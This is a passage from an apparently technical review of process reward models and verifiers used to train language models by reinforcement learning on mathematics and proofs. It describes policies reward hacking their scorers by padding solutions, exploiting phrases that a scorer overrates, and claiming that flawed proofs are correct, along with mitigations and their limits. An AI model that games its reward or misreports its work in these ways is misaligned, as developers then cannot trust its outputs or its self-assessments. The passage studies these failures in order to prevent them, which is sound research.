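Although the bonus is the same everywhere, the update now favours the opening of the long solution, whose steps are all worse, so the model again has an incentive to pad. The proposition also doesn't cover a hack that appears in only some of a group's outputs, as hacks normally do when they start to spread.

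GRPO has the same invariance as VeriGate. It also normalises a single score per solution, so a shared shift in those scores cancels. The runs that used the PRM's product of step scores as the only reward had this protection, but the smaller policy still collapsed.

The gate itself seems to matter much more. The table shows test accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy after training without a KL penalty. The last column is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

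| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Rule checker, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| PRM only, VeriGate's step advantages | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Gate, product of step scores | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Gate, VeriGate's step advantages | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

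Adding the gate to the product of step scores was enough to prevent the collapse. The step advantages helped too, since without the gate, training with them lost far less accuracy than training with the product.

The gains over training with a rule checker alone are small. *VeriGate* reports average relative gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one, or 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the smaller policy's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, finished only 1.2 points behind VeriGate and did better on MATH-500.

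The larger policy did not collapse even when the PRM was its only reward. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.3% with the rule checker. Its size may explain this, but the researchers also trained it differently, updating a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole network. That may have limited how far the policy could move towards reward hacking.

They also looked for hacking by scoring solutions with a second PRM that had played no part in training. Both policies in this comparison solved under 2% of the problems:

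| Training method | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first row is a clear sign of hacking, because the high score disappears when another PRM does the scoring. The researchers take the second row as evidence of better reasoning, but this is less convincing because VeriGate's policy solved no more problems, and the second PRM may prefer the policy's style.

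More of the reward comes from the PRM as the training problems get harder. On DAPO-MATH, the PRM would set the advantages for about four problems in five. The researchers found that its scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, so the gate uses the PRM mostly where it is unreliable. The main runs trained on MATH, so they don't test how bad this would get.

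### Giving the PRM a smaller or shrinking share

A simpler option is to add the PRM's score to the reward for correct answers with a modest weight. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight the rewards for format, accuracy and the PRM's score in the ratio 1:4:3. They take a weighted average of the step scores and divide it by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps, to discourage long solutions. A perfect one-step solution can then earn 0.76 from the PRM, and a perfect ten-step solution only 0.39. This removes the incentive to pad solutions but creates an incentive to write everything as one step, which the larger reward for correct answers has to counter.

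Developers can also give the process reward a substantial weight at first, then reduce it to zero. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* tested this on a video-editing agent that makes film trailers, using a language model to judge every turn of the agent's work. In one run, the weight of this process reward stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it started at 0.5 and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

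| Reward | Average score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, falling weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The process reward seems to have helped early on, when it taught the agent to look at more of the footage, but hurt later. The researchers chose when to reduce its weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a new task would need a trial run to do the same.

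The agent may also have improved on the longest tasks by learning what its grader scores highly, because the same language model supplied the outcome reward during training and graded all the finished work on those tasks. On the two task types that a program grades, removing the process reward partway through training scored slightly lower than never using it on one (0.804 against 0.821) and higher on the other (0.552 against 0.500).

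In mathematics, this schedule would use a rule checker for the reward in the later part of training. The switch would have to come before the policy collapses, because a rule checker can't correct the policy once every solution in a group is wrong.

Experiments with an oracle suggest that a little trusted reward may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues used an oracle's reward at regular intervals in their arithmetic experiments with faulty checkers. Using it at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of stopping at a plateau. To prevent collapse, they had to use the oracle at every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the text that triggered the error.

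### Keeping the scorer up to date

A reward model trained once on old outputs may become less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite this finding from PRIME, a method that updates its process reward model throughout training. The iterative version of DeepSeekMath's method also retrained its reward model, but only between rounds.

Updating the reward model frequently is practical only if labels are easy to obtain. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME needs only a right-or-wrong label for each whole solution. PRIME trains its PRM on these labels for the policy's own recent outputs, then combines the PRM's scores with the outcome reward. It computes advantages as RLOO does.

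The PRM gets step scores out of these labels by a method from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for a solution $y$ is a constant $c$ times the log of how much more likely it finds the solution than a reference model does:

$$c\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t c\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

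Each probability on the right is that of a token given the text before it. Training makes the total high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. Since the total is a sum over tokens, each token's term can serve as its reward.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a possible mismatch, because training fits the PRM's score for the whole solution, but the method then uses its scores for unfinished solutions. Two steps that score +3 and −1 have the same total as two that score +1 and +1, so the PRM can't learn from the solution's label which split is right.

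Online updates should work well against a hack that produces wrong answers. If the policy starts using a phrase that the PRM overrates, the next batch contains wrong solutions with that phrase, and training on their labels lowers the score the PRM gives it. But the labels can't correct flaws in solutions that still reach the right answer, such as padding. They also require reference answers, so PRIME can't replace a rule checker on problems that have none.

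It is unclear how well this prevents hacking in practice. Li and colleagues' *Step-GRPO* paper first describes PRIME as improving step-level reasoning without reward hacking, but later lists it among methods that often show reward hacking. The paper's accuracy figures for PRIME can't show which description is right.

*Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step. The reward model scores a group of solutions, GRPO updates the policy with a KL penalty, and the reward model can then be updated before the next group. Unlike PRIME's PRM, this reward model receives the reference answer, so it has the easier task of judging answers against it. Continual updates make sense for such judges because new strings could still earn undeserved rewards from a judge retrained only once.

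### Correcting for known error rates

Some methods leave the scorer as it is and adjust its verdicts. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that a scorer has a fixed false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a fixed false-negative rate $\rho^-$. They replace each reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the scorer accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct solutions then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect scorer.

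In ordinary GRPO this formula has no effect, because normalisation removes any fixed shift and any positive rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have had without errors. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the formula works there unchanged.

They tested the method on GSM8K with two learned reward models, turning their scores into yes-or-no verdicts. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the altered answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. For a Llama-based outcome reward model, the figures were 21.6% and 32.4%. With Dr. GRPO, the correction helped in all four comparisons:

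| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

In these runs, subtracting the group's average removes the shift that the correction introduces, leaving only division by a constant. With AceMath-7B-RM, this makes every advantage 1.7 times as large. Apart from the overall size of the updates, which an optimiser such as AdamW largely normalises, the effect is the same as keeping the original rewards and cutting the KL coefficient β to 59% of its value, which a developer could do without estimating any error rates.

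The results with ordinary GRPO are also hard to interpret. With the Llama-based reward model, the full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the formula alone, which by their own proof should have no effect, and accuracy fell to 72.8%. They take this as a sign that both parts of the correction are necessary. A more natural interpretation is that accuracy can vary by several points between equivalent runs, in which case a gain of 2.6 points is weak evidence that the correction helps.

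*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested two corrections under GRPO with artificial errors, again at rates of 10% and 20%. One uses the formula above and the other needs only the rate of false rejections. Across six benchmarks and five seeds, both did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards.

None of this helps against errors that the policy can trigger. The formula gives every accepted solution the same value, 1.29, whether it is correct or a successful hack. Remeasuring the error rates during training could make things worse. Suppose a hack spreads until the scorer accepts 70% of wrong solutions while still rejecting 20% of correct ones. The denominator is then 0.1, so the correction multiplies every advantage by ten, including those that reinforce the hack.

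Gupta and Joshi note that no one has tested either of these methods against an exploitable error. They also report that the correction based on false rejections failed when the reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates.

### Grading proofs

A rule checker cannot grade many proofs because they have no final answer to compare. Software such as Lean can check a proof in a formal language, but only against the formal statement of the problem. Gupta and Joshi warn that this statement may not match the intended problem. For proofs in ordinary language, developers need a learned scorer or human graders.

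In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a learned scorer called a *proof verifier*. This is a language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, or 0 if it ignored the required format.

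A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and used these grades to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing flaws lowered the reward.

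The average grade of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave those grades had also supplied the reward, so the rise could partly reflect criticisms that get higher grades without being better.

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to write proofs. They noticed that the policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore required it to assess each proof after writing it. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the policy's own score matches the verifier's and on the quality of the self-assessment. If the written assessment gets full marks, the totals are:

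| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns a higher reward if the model admits the failure than if it claims success. So when every proof in the group fails on a hard problem, GRPO reinforces the honest assessments.

However, the reward measures agreement with the verifier, which differs from honesty when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1. A policy that reports the flaw and gives itself a 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that doesn't mention the flaw gets 1.00. The self-assessment can make the policy more candid about flaws the verifier finds, but it can't protect against those the verifier misses.

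Those flaws will probably cause more problems as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. To counter this, Shao and colleagues retrain the verifier in every round on the policy's new proofs.

To label these proofs, they run the verifier many times on each one and use the meta-verifier to check any flaws it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no flaws in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

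Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 5% of the time and the checks are independent, all 64 checks will miss the flaw only about 4% of the time. If it never detects that kind of flaw, the proof will pass all 64 checks and enter the training data as correct. The policy and the verifier may also fail to detect the same flaws, because each round starts the policy from the verifier's weights.

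The strongest evidence against serious hacking comes from competition problems that experts graded. For each problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then improved the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. This could produce more than 8,000 proofs per problem.

| Competition | Share of points |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% |
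| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 98.3% |

A search this large is a hard test for a scorer because it would tend to pick convincing but wrong proofs if the policy had learned to write them. Accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' simpler verifier began to fall in a much smaller search. Here, the problems that experts judged fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its work.

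Some of the other results are weaker evidence because the model's own verifier did the grading. It graded the 91 in-house problems on which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it measured how much repeated revision improved the proofs. Experts graded the finished model's selected proofs, but Shao and colleagues don't plot expert scores against the verifier's scores over training. The policy may therefore have hacked the verifier in earlier rounds, and retraining may have repaired the damage before the final round.
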